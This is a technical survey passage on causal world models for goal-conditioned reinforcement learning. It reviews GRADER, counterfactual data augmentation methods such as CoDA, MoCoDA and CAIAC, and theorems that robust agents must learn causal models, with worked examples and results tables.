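All arrows run from one time step to the next, so their direction is known. This avoids a common difficulty in causal discovery, where several graphs with different arrow directions can fit the same data. Ding and colleagues prove that only the true graph can result if the tests make no mistakes and the data are good enough.

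For discrete variables, GRADER uses Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. It adds an arrow if the probability of such a large discrepancy under independence is below η = 0.01. A larger η therefore gives more arrows, as the paper's appendix states, although the main text has it the other way round.

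In the published procedure, this test looks at only two variables at a time. Suppose the arm has dropped 1,000 objects, half of them hexagons, and 80% of the objects had their usual training colour:

| Colour | Fits | Does not fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pink | 400 | 100 |
| Blue | 100 | 400 |

If colour and fit were independent, each cell would contain about 250 objects. The test statistic is

4 × (150² / 250) = 360,

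far above the 6.6 that the threshold requires, so colour gets a false arrow.

A conditional test would avoid this mistake. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024) prove in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* that, under standard assumptions, a variable is a parent exactly when it still carries information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Among the example's 500 hexagons, the pink and blue ones all fit, so colour adds no information and gets no arrow. GRADER does use a conditional test for continuous variables.

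Pairwise tests can also miss real arrows. If flipping either of two switches toggles the same light, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on unless you also know the position of the other.

### When no test can separate two variables

If every object in the data has its training colour, even a conditional test fails. Neither shape nor colour adds information once the other is known, so the test rejects both arrows and the model can no longer predict what fits. A pairwise test keeps both arrows, so the network can still rely on colour.

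The preference for sparse graphs doesn't help either. A graph with an arrow only from shape and one with an arrow only from colour have the same number of arrows and predict the training data equally well, so J is the same for both. The missing requirement is called positivity in causal inference. Zeng and colleagues define it for treatment effects as the requirement that every treatment has some chance of occurring at every value of the background variables. Here, the training data would need to include some blue hexagons.

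GRADER can get around this problem because training goals restrict what the agent has to achieve but not which actions it can take. In Ding and colleagues' stacking environment, the agent chooses the shape and colour of each object it adds, from five shapes and five colours. The published settings make 40% of its actions random. A random action has a four in five chance of giving a shape a colour other than its training colour, so about 32% of all actions (0.4 × 0.8) break the correlation. The data can therefore contain many blue hexagons even though no training goal includes one.

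A real arm with a box of pink hexagons can't do this because it can't repaint them. Exploration can't separate two properties that the agent cannot change independently, and an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't explore at all. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes an agent that intervenes to avoid learning spurious arrows, but this too works only for variables the agent can influence. If the agent can't change the color, someone has to add a few blue hexagons to the training objects.

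### Does a better policy lead to a better graph?

Ding and colleagues argue that the three steps of the training loop reinforce each other. Their argument has four parts:

1. A more accurate graph gives a model that predicts at least as well.
2. A more accurate model gives a better planner. If the model's transition probabilities are within ε_m of the true ones, the planner's value is within γ/(1 − γ)² · ε_m of the best possible.
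3. A better planner brings the visited states closer to the goals. The total variation distance between their distributions is at most 1 − (1 − γ) · V, where V is the planner's value.
4. Once the visited states cover all the training goals, error-free tests get at most M − 1 arrows wrong, where M is the number of state variables.

The bounds are loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in the second part is 9,900 and the largest possible value is 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_m is below about 0.01. With ten variables, the fourth part allows nine wrong arrows, so all nine links in a ten-variable chain could be wrong.

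The first part can also fail when colour reveals shape in the training data, which is the situation that causes trouble. Suppose the graph lacks the arrow from shape to "in the hole". Adding a false arrow from colour then improves predictions on the training data, even though the graph now has two errors instead of one.

The third part also has a drawback, because it uses the training goals. As the planner improves, its chosen actions produce more pink hexagons and fewer blue ones, and only the random actions still mix the colours. A better policy may therefore strengthen a spurious correlation, even as it covers more of the events that random behaviour rarely produces.

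The experiments support the claimed cycle for rare events. In one environment, a door opens only if the agent stands next to it with the key, which almost never happens by chance. When GRADER learned from data from a random policy, it couldn't find the correct graph, and its test reward on the basic version of this task was 13.8 instead of 64.2. The wrong graph may not be the only reason for the low reward, because this variant presumably learned its transition model from the same poor data. In the simple stacking environment, random data were enough to find the correct graph.

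### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem combines the four parts into a bound on the gap between the best objective J* and the one that GRADER achieves, Ĵ:

|J* − Ĵ| ≤ [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · ε_m · T + log( (1 − ε_G)/ε_G ) · (M − 1).

T is the number of steps in an episode. The first part of the bound covers errors in the model and the planner, and the second part covers errors in the graph. With γ = 0.99, T = 30 and a model error of 0.001, the first part is already about 297. With ten variables and ε_G = 0.1, the second part is about 20.

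The theorem also requires every training goal to have a probability above γ/(1 − γ) · ε_m, which is 99 times the model error ε_m when γ = 0.99. With 25 equally likely goals, ε_m would have to be below about 0.0004. The proof assumes that the best policy reaches the goal in a single step, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may loosen for longer tasks.

A more basic limitation is that the bound does not include p_test(g). J measures how well the method explains trajectories collected in training. In the example where every hexagon is pink, a model that uses only colour can achieve the same J as one that uses only shape, even though the colour model fails completely after the swap. We therefore cannot tell from a small gap in J which of the two the agent has learned.

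The second part of the argument gives a better reason to expect robustness. If the model is accurate for *every* state and action, including those with blue hexagons, the planner does well for any goal, regardless of p_test. The hard part is showing that the model is accurate in states absent from its training data, which the theorem doesn't do because it takes ε_m as given.

A correct, sparse causal graph makes it much easier to predict accurately in unfamiliar states. Ten variables with five values each have nearly ten million possible states, but a variable with two parents has only 25 possible inputs. If the training data cover those 25, the variable's predictor can be accurate in millions of unfamiliar states. This holds only if the tests used to learn the graph find the right parents and every relevant combination of parent values occurs in training.

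### The assumptions

The method depends on several conditions that a designer would have to check:

- The state comes already divided into meaningful variables, such as shape and colour. Ding and colleagues gave their agents the true state instead of images. Learning such variables from images is a separate problem, which *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), for example, tries to solve.
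- The agent observes all the variables.
- No hidden factor influences two or more of them. If pink plastic were heavier than blue plastic and the agent couldn't observe weight, colour would seem to affect how far an object slides.
- Every real influence leaves a trace in the data. Two effects that cancel exactly would violate this condition, known as faithfulness.
- One graph applies at all times. The strength of an influence may vary with the situation, but the set of arrows may not.

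The predictor for each variable must also extrapolate when a goal requires new values of the variable's parents. The graph determines which inputs a network receives, but not what the network predicts when those inputs fall outside their training range. For instance, a graph learned on the right half of a table does not guarantee that the predictors will be accurate on the left half.

### Nine tasks in three environments

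Ding and colleagues built three environments, each with three versions. In the first version, training and test goals come from the same distribution. In the second, a correlation in the training goals no longer holds in the test goals. In the third, the test goals have more parts than the training goals.

In Stack, inspired by the CausalWorld benchmark, the agent stacks objects to match given shapes and colours. In the broken-correlation version, each shape always has the same colour in training, but shapes and colours are mixed at test. In the version with more parts, stacks have at most two objects in training and up to five at test.

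In Unlock, the agent moves through a grid, picks up a key and opens a door. The key and the door are always in the same row during training but can be anywhere at test time. The version with more parts has two doors.

In Crash, the goal is to make a self-driving car and a pedestrian collide, to generate dangerous scenarios. The self-driving car brakes for anything it detects, so a collision happens only if another vehicle blocks its view. The agent controls the pedestrian and three other vehicles, two of which are irrelevant. The pedestrian's initial distance from the self-driving car is constant in training but varies during testing. The version with more parts has two pedestrians.

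The table shows average test rewards. The full-graph variant is identical to GRADER except that every predictor receives every variable. PETS also plans by random shooting, using a set of ordinary neural networks as its model. ICIN receives the true causal graph but learns its policy by imitating an expert.

| Task | GRADER | Full graph | PETS | ICIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack, same goals | 95.6 | 92.9 | 97.2 | 71.8 |
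| Stack, broken correlation | 97.6 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Stack, more parts | 93.7 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 58.6 |
| Unlock, same goals | 64.2 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 31.7 |
| Unlock, broken correlation | 61.4 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| Unlock, more parts | 82.1 | 53.7 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Crash, same goals | 91.5 | 69.8 | 52.3 | 27.9 |
| Crash, broken correlation | 84.3 | 52.6 | 44.6 | 15.8 |
| Crash, more parts | 84.7 | 42.0 | 37.1 | 7.8 |

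GRADER scored highest in all six tasks with shifted goals. With familiar goals, PETS was slightly ahead in Stack, and ICIL, a baseline that learns features shared across several tasks, was slightly ahead in Unlock with 67.1. The scores are rewards, not success rates. GRADER's higher score with two doors than with one suggests that the scale varies between tasks, so comparisons are safest within a row.

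### Separating the graph from the planning

GRADER differs from a standard goal-conditioned policy in two ways: it plans with a model, and the model follows a causal graph. The full-graph variant keeps the planner and the separate predictors but removes the effect of the graph. Averages over the three environments, calculated from the table, show how much difference this makes:

| Test goals | GRADER | Full graph | PETS |
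| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 83.8 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Broken correlation | 81.1 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| More parts | 86.8 | 57.1 | 46.4 |

The learned graph added about 8 points on familiar goals and 29 or 30 points on shifted ones. Planning alone gave little protection against the shift. When the correlation broke, both planners without a learned graph lost more than 20 points, while GRADER lost fewer than three. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that causal structure helps with goal shift, because nearly everything else stays the same. The exception is that each variant collects its own data. A worse model leads to worse plans and then worse data, so the gap includes this feedback as well as the direct effect of irrelevant inputs.

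The gap also depends on how thoroughly the training data break the correlation. In Stack, random actions mix shapes and colours, so the full-graph model had plenty of examples showing that colour doesn't determine shape and could learn this without a graph. It still scored 86.0 after the correlation was broken. In Unlock, the agent can't move the door to another row, and the full-graph model fell from 63.8 to 18.3.

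Another experiment on this version of Unlock replaced the learned graph with fixed graphs that ranged from the best one to the full one. Rewards rose steadily as the graph became more accurate, so the advantage was probably not an accident of training. All the inaccurate graphs had extra arrows. Missing arrows might do more damage, because a predictor can't learn the effect of a parent that is left out of its inputs, however much data it has.

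Having the correct graph isn't enough, since ICIN had it from the start and still scored well below GRADER everywhere. When the correlation broke, ICIN's scores hardly changed in Stack and Unlock but fell by almost half in Crash. In that version of Unlock, it beat both planners without a learned graph. The true graph may have made ICIN robust in Stack and Unlock, while imitation kept its overall performance low.

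Performance also depends on how the graph is found. Ding and colleagues tried learning the strength of all the arrows by gradient descent, with the rest of the method unchanged. With the correlation broken, this variant scored 90.5 in Stack but only 23.1 in Unlock. It scored only 8.4 in Crash with two pedestrians. It also found the graph more slowly, and its results varied more between runs. Gradient methods have since improved, and Ding's follow-up, *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), uses one that penalizes unnecessary arrows.

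The study has two gaps. It doesn't compare GRADER with the standard methods of goal-conditioned learning, because none of its baselines is built around hindsight relabelling. Also, the only baseline that uses neither a model nor a graph, a soft actor-critic agent, scored close to zero in Unlock even with familiar goals.

The reward probably also helped the planner in Stack. Each object has 25 combinations of shape and colour, so a stack of five has nearly ten million possible sequences, and the planner sampled only 500. It could hardly have built tall stacks if only an exact match counted. Ding and colleagues describe a graded reward based on the distance to the goal, and this partial credit would let the planner get one object right at a time.

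### Recovering known graphs in Chemistry

Chemistry is a benchmark with a known causal graph. It consists of coloured nodes, and changing the colour of one node can change the colours of others further along the graph. The agent has ten steps to match a set of target colours. In the test of goal shift, all nodes share a target colour in training but have random target colours at test.

The table gives the average number of wrong arrows that GRADER and the gradient variant found in ten-node graphs, then success rates under goal shift in five-node graphs. In a collider, several nodes influence one. In a chain, each node influences the next. A jungle graph branches, and in a dense graph, each node influences all later ones.

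| True graph | Wrong arrows, GRADER | Wrong arrows, gradient | Success, GRADER (%) | Success, full-graph model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collider | 3.7 | 15.4 | 95.8 | 87.8 |
| Chain | 2.8 | 14.0 | 82.3 | 52.9 |
| Jungle | 7.0 | 13.8 | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Dense | 2.4 | 11.0 | 83.9 | 54.2 |

GRADER classified 98% to 99% of possible arrows correctly, but accuracy overstates how well any method does when most possible arrows don't exist. In the jungle, about one in seven of the arrows GRADER found was false. Other methods do better on similar graphs. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) reports accuracies of 99% to 100%, and *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) reports nearly perfect recovery.

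The learned graph raised success by an average of 23 points under goal shift, compared with 10 points on familiar goals. The other environments showed the same pattern, but the tests with familiar goals used ten nodes instead of five, so problem size may explain part of the difference. On the shifted collider, two other causal methods succeeded about 97% of the time, slightly more often than GRADER.

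### Hidden causes and changing influences

Other researchers have since tested GRADER in situations where its assumptions may not hold. In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues study hidden factors that affect both the state and the goal, such as an unobserved change in an object's shape. In their tests, GRADER recovered about 98% to 100% of the causal graph in Chemistry but only 82.3% in a robot manipulation environment.

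Its success rates on three altered manipulation tasks were still 88.9% for lifting, 81.6% for wiping and 86.9% for stacking. Their own method, which drops the assumption of no hidden causes, reached 94.6%, 96.9% and 89.9%. Only the difference in wiping is large compared with the variation between runs. The altered wiping task had higher table friction, which changes the dynamics, so it isn't purely a test of new goals.

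Assuming a single graph seems to cause more serious trouble. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a home robot. When a door is closed, only the objects in the same room matter for predicting what happens in that room, but when it is open, those in the next room matter too. A single graph has to include every arrow that is ever needed, so the model receives irrelevant inputs when the door is closed.

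They tested this in a version of Chemistry where every node can influence all later ones, unless the first node is red, in which case only the first node influences the others. At test, the first node was always red, and some of the other nodes gave noisy readings. These noisy nodes were irrelevant to the agent's task, which was to match the colours of the remaining nodes.

| Model | Reward in training | Reward with two noisy nodes |
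| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| GRADER | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| True single graph | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| Separate graph for each context | 19.3 | 15.3 |

Even with the true single graph, the agent lost more than half of its reward and did no better than GRADER, so mistakes in discovering the graph can't be the only cause of GRADER's weakness here. The test adds noise to the observations instead of changing the distribution of goals, but the same problem could arise whenever new goals lead the agent into a context that was rare in training.

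### How many variables the method can handle

Ding and colleagues say GRADER's main limitation is the number of variables. With M state variables and N action variables, GRADER has to test M × (M + N) possible arrows, and conditional tests take longer when there are more variables to condition on.

Yu and colleagues measured how long causal discovery takes on fixed datasets that they had collected with random actions. GRADER took 114 seconds with 12 variables, 927 seconds with 24 and about 7,000 seconds with 44. Doubling the number of variables from 12 to 24 made it about eight times slower, which is consistent with the time growing as the cube of the number of variables. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, which tests arrows using its own model's predictions, took 16 seconds with 44 variables.

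Predictions were also less accurate in larger environments. In the environment with 12 variables, GRADER predicted unfamiliar states far better than an ordinary network did, but worse than a graph neural network with no learned causal structure. With 44 variables, it predicted poorly even on new data from the training distribution. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to a shortage of data. Removing false arrows from the graph doesn't help if the training data contain too few combinations of values for a variable's true parents.

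Their own method shares arrows and parameters among objects of the same type, so that what it learns about one object applies to all the others. They tested planning in a grid world where a mouse has to find food and avoid monsters and traps:

| Model | Return, familiar starts | Return, unfamiliar starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRADER | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Shared parameters, full graph | 77.9 | 62.2 |
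| Shared parameters, learned graph | 80.1 | 75.1 |

Sharing parameters accounted for most of the improvement. The learned graph made little difference when the starting states were familiar and more when they were unfamiliar, though results varied considerably between runs. GRADER could not collect its own data in these tests, so they leave out the part of the method that improved its results in Unlock and Crash.

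In a StarCraft II battle with 66 variables, the full graph did slightly better than the learned one. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because many of the variables influence each other and planning rarely led to states unlike those in the training data. They expect a causal graph to help most when the true graph is sparse and the test data differ greatly from the training data.

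## Other uses of causal structure: recombined data and object interactions

A single causal graph like GRADER's needs an arrow between almost every pair of objects on a crowded table, because any two could collide. But few objects touch during any single step. Two objects that don't affect each other during a step are locally independent. Researchers have used this local independence to build training examples of arrangements nobody recorded, and to decide which relabelled goals to keep.

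### Swapping parts of two recordings

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced the swapping method, called CoDA. Suppose three recorded steps each show an arm pushing a red block while a blue block lies still, with positions measured in centimetres along a table.

| Recorded step | Red block | Blue block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 → 12 | 30 |
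| B | 24 → 26 | 55 |
| C | 50 → 52 | 90 |

The blocks are well apart in every step, so the push would have gone the same way with the blue block somewhere else. Pairing each of the three pushes with each of the three blue positions gives nine combinations, six of them new. Two of the six are invalid because the blocks might touch. The push from B with the blue block from A leaves them 4 cm apart, and the push from C with the blue block from B leaves them 3 cm apart. The other four are valid new training examples.

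With n recorded steps and m independent parts, there are nᵐ combinations before this check. A hundred steps give 10,000 combinations with two parts and a million with three.

CoDA first identifies which variables influence which in each recorded step. In the example, the arm, its action and the red block form one connected part, and the blue block forms another. CoDA then swaps a part between two steps if it is separate in both. It repeats the analysis on each resulting step and discards the step if the swapped part is no longer separate. The analysis can use a simple rule, such as "objects more than 10 cm apart are independent", or the attention weights of a Transformer trained to predict the next state.

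Hindsight relabelling is a special case of the same idea in which the goal is swapped. Swapping objects requires more care. If only one of two rooms has an icy floor, a slide recorded there is impossible in the other, even though the pattern of influences is the same in both.

The method also can't put the blue block at 70 cm, because no recording shows it there. It rearranges familiar positions, which could help when test goals break correlations in the training data or when starts and goals are paired in new ways, but not when goals lie in a new region.

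In a version of Pong, adding an equal amount of recombined data to 25,000 recorded steps raised success from 13% to 44%. With 250,000 recorded steps, success rose only from 78% to 85%. In a pushing task and a harder one with two sliding pucks, agents that used HER learned about twice as fast with CoDA, although they used the 10 cm rule instead of a learned analysis. The experiments measure how much data an agent needs for a task it trains on, so they provide little evidence about goal shift.

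### Simulating combinations that no recording contains

CoDA can only swap parts that are completely separate. If a robot's hook touches two boxes at once, the hook connects everything, so CoDA has nothing to swap. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) replaces the copying with a learned model that predicts each variable from its current causal parents. The model can learn about the hook and the first box from some recordings and about the hook and the second box from others.

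They also derived how much data such a model needs. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, k the number of separate mechanisms, and m the number of different patterns of influence that occur. To keep every prediction within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ c · m · k² · ( |S|²|A| / m² )^(1/k) · log( |S||A|/δ ) / ε²

training steps, where c is a constant. For a model that treats the state as a single unit, the corresponding requirement is

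N ≥ c · |S|²|A| · log( |S||A|/δ ) / ε².

Suppose there are four objects with 100 possible places each, 16 actions and a single pattern of influence. Ignoring constants and the factors that both formulas share, the ordinary model needs 1.6 × 10¹⁷ steps and the factored model needs 320,000. The factored model's requirement grows so slowly that, in a large enough environment, it is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, so the model must be accurate for pairs that are not in its training data.

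The saving shrinks if many patterns of influence occur. Each of k objects can have any of 2ᵏ sets of parents, which allows 2^(k²) patterns (the paper gives the smaller figure of k · 2ᵏ). Four objects allow 65,536 patterns, which raises the requirement in the example to about 82 million, still far below the ordinary model's. The theorem applies to finite tables and assumes that the designers know the pattern for every state. It also requires enough data for every combination of a variable's parents, so it covers only new combinations of familiar parts.

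A policy doesn't automatically gain this ability from the model, because two billiard balls that are independent now may collide ten steps later, which makes the value of a shot depend on both. MoCoDA therefore uses the model to simulate steps from new combinations of states and actions, and trains an ordinary offline method on the simulated data.

The hardest test used a simulated robot that sweeps boxes with a hook. In every recording, the robot swept exactly one of two boxes to a side of the table. The test required both boxes on the same side, an arrangement that never appeared in the data. The results table gives success rates in percent for BCQ and TD3-BC, two offline methods that keep the policy close to its training data.

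| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Simulated, unfactored model | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Simulated, factored model | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| Simulated and rebalanced, unfactored model | 15.3 | 26.0 |
| Simulated and rebalanced, factored model | 64.7 | 84.0 |

This result is direct evidence on a new goal, and training on the raw recordings fails nearly completely. Rebalancing the data matters because combinations of rare events are even rarer. If each box is at the side in 10% of the data, combining their positions independently puts both there in only 1%. Pitis and colleagues evened out the distribution of the boxes' joint positions, which tripled BCQ's success with the factored model but hardly changed it with the unfactored one. Apparently the unfactored model could not simulate the unusual arrangements accurately enough for more of them to help.

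The result depends on a good deal of prior knowledge. The designers supplied the causal structure and chose the rebalancing because they knew the task involved both boxes. They also trained the policy for this one task, so the experiment does not show how a policy trained for many goals would divide its effort among them.

### Finding what the arm controls

Learning the full pattern of influences is difficult, and mistakes are costly. A false arrow only prevents a valid swap, whereas a missing one can produce a step that breaks the laws of physics. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem by assuming that objects don't affect each other and asking only which of them the robot's action can affect. For object j in state s, they measure

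C_j(s) = I( S′_j ; A | S = s ) = E_a[ KL( P(s′_j|s,a) ‖ P(s′_j|s) ) ].

CAIAC scores each object by the mutual information between the action and the object's next state. A kettle out of the arm's reach will be in the same place after any action, so its score is zero. If an object's score is below a threshold in two recordings, CAIAC swaps the object's states between them.

In one simulated kitchen experiment, the cabinet was open in every demonstration of opening the microwave and closed in every demonstration of moving the kettle. The policy was then tested on opening the microwave with the cabinet closed. It failed when trained without data augmentation and reached a success rate of about 20% with CoDA. With CAIAC, it did as well as on the familiar kettle task.

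They also trained on the full set of kitchen demonstrations and put each object that wasn't part of the task into a random state half the time. Success rates are in percent.

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kettle | 81 | 18 | 7 |
| Microwave | 75 | 7 | 1 |
| Sliding cabinet | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Burner | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Light switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

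The kettle and microwave results are impressive, but the method barely helped with the other four tasks. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations lack the movements needed to do those tasks from the arm's initial position, and swapping the surrounding objects can't add those movements.

These tests changed the starting states but kept the goals familiar. The start-goal pairs were new, so the results are relevant to broken correlations, but they don't show whether a policy could produce an arrangement that never occurred in the data.

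CoDA did badly here because its attention weights suggested that actions had little influence on anything, including the arm itself, so it could separate the arm's movements from the actions that caused them. In a task with two cubes, CoDA's recombined data made the policy worse than no augmentation. CAIAC also produces a small share of impossible steps because it doesn't recheck a step after swapping. Rechecking would require its influence model to evaluate unfamiliar states. CAIAC's assumption would also fail on a crowded table where cubes push each other.

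Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, swap variables that have no influence on the reward and report faster learning across 39 tasks. This criterion doesn't suit goal-conditioned learning well, because a variable that is irrelevant to one goal may be central to another. It also doesn't establish that the variable has no effect on other objects.

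*Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) aims to train policies that handle moving objects using demonstrations with still ones, so the dynamics differ between the demonstrations and the task. It goes beyond the recorded positions by moving an object virtually and adjusting the arm's actions to keep the hand in the same position relative to the object.

### Keeping only goals the agent influenced

Local independence also helps with the mismatch between relabelled and requested goals. An untrained arm usually misses the block it should push. Hindsight relabelling then treats the block's unchanged position as the goal and counts the episode as a success, although test goals are rarely already met at the start. In air hockey, where an episode ends when the puck reaches the agent's side, relabelling can reward the agent for missing the puck.

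Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep a relabelled goal only if the agent helped to bring it about. Checking whether the object moved isn't enough, because the puck moves even when nobody hits it. They ask instead whether the object would have behaved differently if another object had been absent. Object i interacts with object j during a step if

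p( s′_j | s ) ≠ p( s′_j | s without i ).

Nobody can observe the second probability for a step that has already happened, so a learned model estimates it. The model trains on episodes with different sets of objects or, if the objects are always present, on simulated absences. If removing i makes the recorded outcome sufficiently less likely, the method counts this as an interaction. It then looks for a chain of interactions over time from the agent's action to the target object, such as from the arm to a tool and from the tool to a block. Without such a chain, the episode supplies no relabelled goals.

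On test sets where half the cases were interactions, the detector was wrong 7.2% of the time in a simulated kitchen, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method. The difference was smaller in block pushing, where the error rates were 5.1% and 6.2%. With six variables that influenced each other in arbitrary ways, the detector's error rate was 25.1%, so detection remains difficult outside simple physical scenes.

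Filtering the goals made learning up to four times as sample-efficient. Filtering with learned interactions worked about as well as filtering with true contacts from the simulator, and sometimes better, perhaps because the detector ignores contacts that barely move the object. In a plot of 3,000 goals, filtering also removed many cases where the object was already at its goal, which brought the relabelled goals closer to the requested ones.

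The requested goals came from the same distribution in training and evaluation, so the experiment shows that correcting p_relabel speeds up learning, but not that the policy can handle a different p_test. The filter discards relabelled examples of leaving an object alone, so it could do harm if the test included many objects that should stay where they are. Chuck and colleagues expect little benefit in tasks such as walking, where interactions between objects matter less.

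### Causal models with less given in advance

Researchers have since tried to relax GRADER's assumptions about hidden causes, the certainty of the graph and the variables that designers supply. Their tests often change the environment instead of the goal, so the results provide limited evidence about goal shift.

BECAUSE comes from a team that includes several of GRADER's researchers and learns from fixed data that hidden factors may have distorted. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, distinguish factors that link states to the demonstrator's actions from factors that affect what happens next. Their model has the form

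T(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M μ(s′),

where φ and μ are learned descriptions of the current step and the next state. M is a matrix with few nonzero entries, which serves as the causal graph between the two descriptions. The method finds these entries with statistical tests like GRADER's. Its planner subtracts an uncertainty score from the expected reward, which discourages routes through poorly recorded situations.

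The 18 test tasks vary the quality of the data and the context of the environment, and Lin and colleagues report better results than existing offline methods. The reward is goal-conditioned, but the changes don't isolate the effect of new goals. Their error bound also grows with

Σ_h E_π*[ 1 / √n(s_h,a_h) ],

where n counts how often the data contain each step of the best policy's route. If a new goal requires a step that nobody recorded, the bound is infinite. Its guarantee also assumes that M stays the same at test.

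Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, learn a distribution over causal graphs rather than a single graph. They train an unrestricted network to predict the robot's next state, measure how much each input contributes to each output, and convert these contributions into a probability for each arrow in the graph. A second model then samples a graph for every prediction. Using one fixed graph reduced performance by 3.2% when balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8% when pushing an object with an arm.

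All of their robustness tests changed the sensors or the dynamics, for example by freezing a reading or altering the strength of the controls. In the hexagon problem, the data don't determine whether shape or colour matters. Sampling graphs could let the planner allow for both possibilities, but only if the trained network that produces the probabilities doesn't give either arrow a very low one. If that network relies on colour, the arrow from colour will receive a high probability and the one from shape may receive a low one.

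Language can supply part of the causal structure. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, divide instructions such as "push puck" into a verb and an object. Their model takes images as input and learns one part of its hidden state for the verb and another for the object. They prove that these parts can be recovered if each type of word takes enough values and several technical conditions hold. For example, if the object part consists of five numbers, the instructions must name at least six different objects.

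The model was trained on 18 simulated manipulation tasks. Seven of the nine test tasks set new goals by combining familiar verbs and objects in new ways. On these seven, the model had higher success rates than DreamerV3, a standard world model. Results were mixed on the other two tasks, which had an unfamiliar word.

The agent also practised each test task for 250,000 steps, almost as many as the average of about 278,000 steps per training task (5 million in total). The results are evidence that familiar components speed up learning of a new goal, but they don't show that a policy can reach that goal without further training.

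*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing new goals. Its method, FIOC-WM, divides images into objects and separates each object's fixed properties, such as colour, from its changing ones, such as position. It learns which objects interact at each step. A high-level policy chooses a sequence of interactions, such as arm with kettle and then kettle with stove, and a low-level policy carries them out.

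Some tests changed the objects' properties or combined them in new ways, while others required new combinations of skills. The skill tests are the most relevant to goal shift because they require the agent to achieve a longer or different set of outcomes. On these tests, FIOC-WM succeeded 81% of the time in a pushing and switching environment and 73% in a kitchen, compared with 73% and 65% for EIT, an object-centric method without a world model. With new object properties in the pushing environment, however, TD-MPC2, a world model without explicit objects, did better than FIOC-WM, succeeding 95% of the time compared with 91%.

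In an ablation on Libero, a set of household manipulation tasks, replacing the interaction graph with one that connected every object to every other lowered success on new combinations from 70% to 52%. Success on single tasks also fell by 18 points, from 81% to 63%. The graph seems to have helped about equally in both settings, so the ablation gives little evidence that it improves robustness to change in particular. In GRADER's experiments, by contrast, the learned graph helped far more under shifted goals than under familiar ones.

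FIOC-WM also relies on a pretrained model to find the objects, and its interaction model mostly generalises to types of object it has already seen. CoDA, MoCoDA and CAIAC do not have to find objects, because they start from a state that is already divided into them. A robot with only a camera would have to divide the scene itself, and if it merged two touching cubes into one object, no later analysis could swap them or detect that one had pushed the other.

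## Theorems on whether reaching varied goals requires a model of the environment

Experiments such as GRADER's show that a learned causal model can make an agent more robust. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved two theorems with a stronger conclusion, that any agent that is robust enough must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

Under guarantees like GRADER's, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change. It doesn't follow that every robust agent must contain such a model. Even if this is true, designers wouldn't have to build in a causal graph, since an ordinary network might learn the same information on its own.

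Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove both claims for a certain class of decisions. The first and easier claim is that anyone who has the true causal model can work out the best policy for any objective over its variables, after any intervention. If the model's probabilities are off by a small ε, the loss grows in proportion to ε. A real agent would also have to plan well, because the result only describes what could be computed from the model.

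### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

For the second claim, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Experimenters may apply any local intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. They may also pick an intervention at random with known probabilities. The agent receives a description of the change and returns a policy. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy.

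If the agent is optimal under all these changes, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. This model may lack some weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities, for example when a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

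The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose 60% of the objects in a bin are pink hexagons and the rest are blue boxes. The agent predicts whether the next object will fit a hexagonal hole, and earns 1 if it is right. It can't see the object, but it knows that someone will paint the object pink with probability q and will otherwise block the hole.

Paint doesn't change an object's shape, so the object fits with probability 0.6q. The best prediction switches from "won't fit" to "will fit" at 0.6q = 1/2, or q ≈ 0.83. An observer who sees the switch there can work backwards:

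P( fits | do(colour = pink) ) = 1 / (2 × 0.83) ≈ 0.6.

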